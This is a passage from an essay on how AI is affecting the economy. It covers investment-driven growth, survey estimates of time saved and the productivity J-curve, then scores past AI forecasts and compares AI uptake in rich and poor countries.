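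This boost depends on spending continuing to rise. If companies spent the same amount the following year, the contribution to growth would be zero, and if they spent less it would be negative, however much people were using AI. Fast growth during a building boom or a slump in construction is therefore only weak evidence of whether AI is making the economy more productive.

Use of AI should show up in productivity, but so far the expected effect is small. Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI saved American workers 1.6% of all working hours in August 2025. If workers had spent that time producing more, output per hour would have been up to 1.6% higher, or about half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT appeared. That is large compared with productivity growth of 2% a year, but normal variation from year to year can easily hide it.

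People may also keep the time they save or spend it on extra checking. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Users saved about 3% of their time on average, but AI made no significant difference to their pay or recorded hours. The data end in 2024, before agents became common, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about the AI of late 2026.

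Official figures could miss real gains for two reasons. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that a new general-purpose technology makes firms spend heavily on things that statisticians hardly count, such as retraining staff and reorganizing work. Statisticians count the hours spent on this but not most of what those hours produce, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. GDP also leaves out most of the benefit people get from free services. If a tenant avoids eviction with a free chatbot's help instead of paying a lawyer $500, she is better off, but measured output falls.

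### Which forecasts have held

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The public and superforecasters underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

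This is a strong reason to distrust anyone who argues against rapid change on the grounds that AI's abilities improve slowly. It is less relevant to how widely AI is used. Of Todd's two examples, a FrontierMath score measures what models can do in a test, and only revenue depends on people choosing to use them. Even revenue can grow quickly while use stays concentrated, because a few companies running agents can spend more than millions of subscribers. Revenue of $100 billion is also less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, and would have to double about seven times to reach 10%.

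Forecasts that AI would reach many people quickly have held up well, though OpenAI missed its own target by seven months. People took up chatbots faster than they had taken up computers or the internet, as the optimists expected. Narayanan and Kapoor, who never denied that this could happen, predicted that organisations would take decades to change how they work, and the evidence on firms and productivity fits this so far. But the same evidence would fit almost any forecast. Amodei's accelerated decade, in either version, has hardly begun, so ordinary productivity growth in 2026 doesn't contradict him either.

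Evidence should distinguish between the two views within a few years. In Bick and colleagues' surveys, working hours spent with AI rose by about two-fifths in nine months. If that rate continued from August 2025, they would reach a third of all American working hours in the second half of 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to explain either why such deep use had produced little extra output or why organisations had changed so much sooner than they expected.

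Poor countries have fallen further behind, as predicted, when the gap is measured in percentage points or in Claude use per person, but not when it is measured as the ratio between Microsoft's two groups. All three measures compare how many people use AI or how much they use it. Nobody yet publishes a regular comparison of what people in rich and poor countries gain from AI. Use is a poor substitute for that, because the Kenyan business owners who lost money counted as users too.
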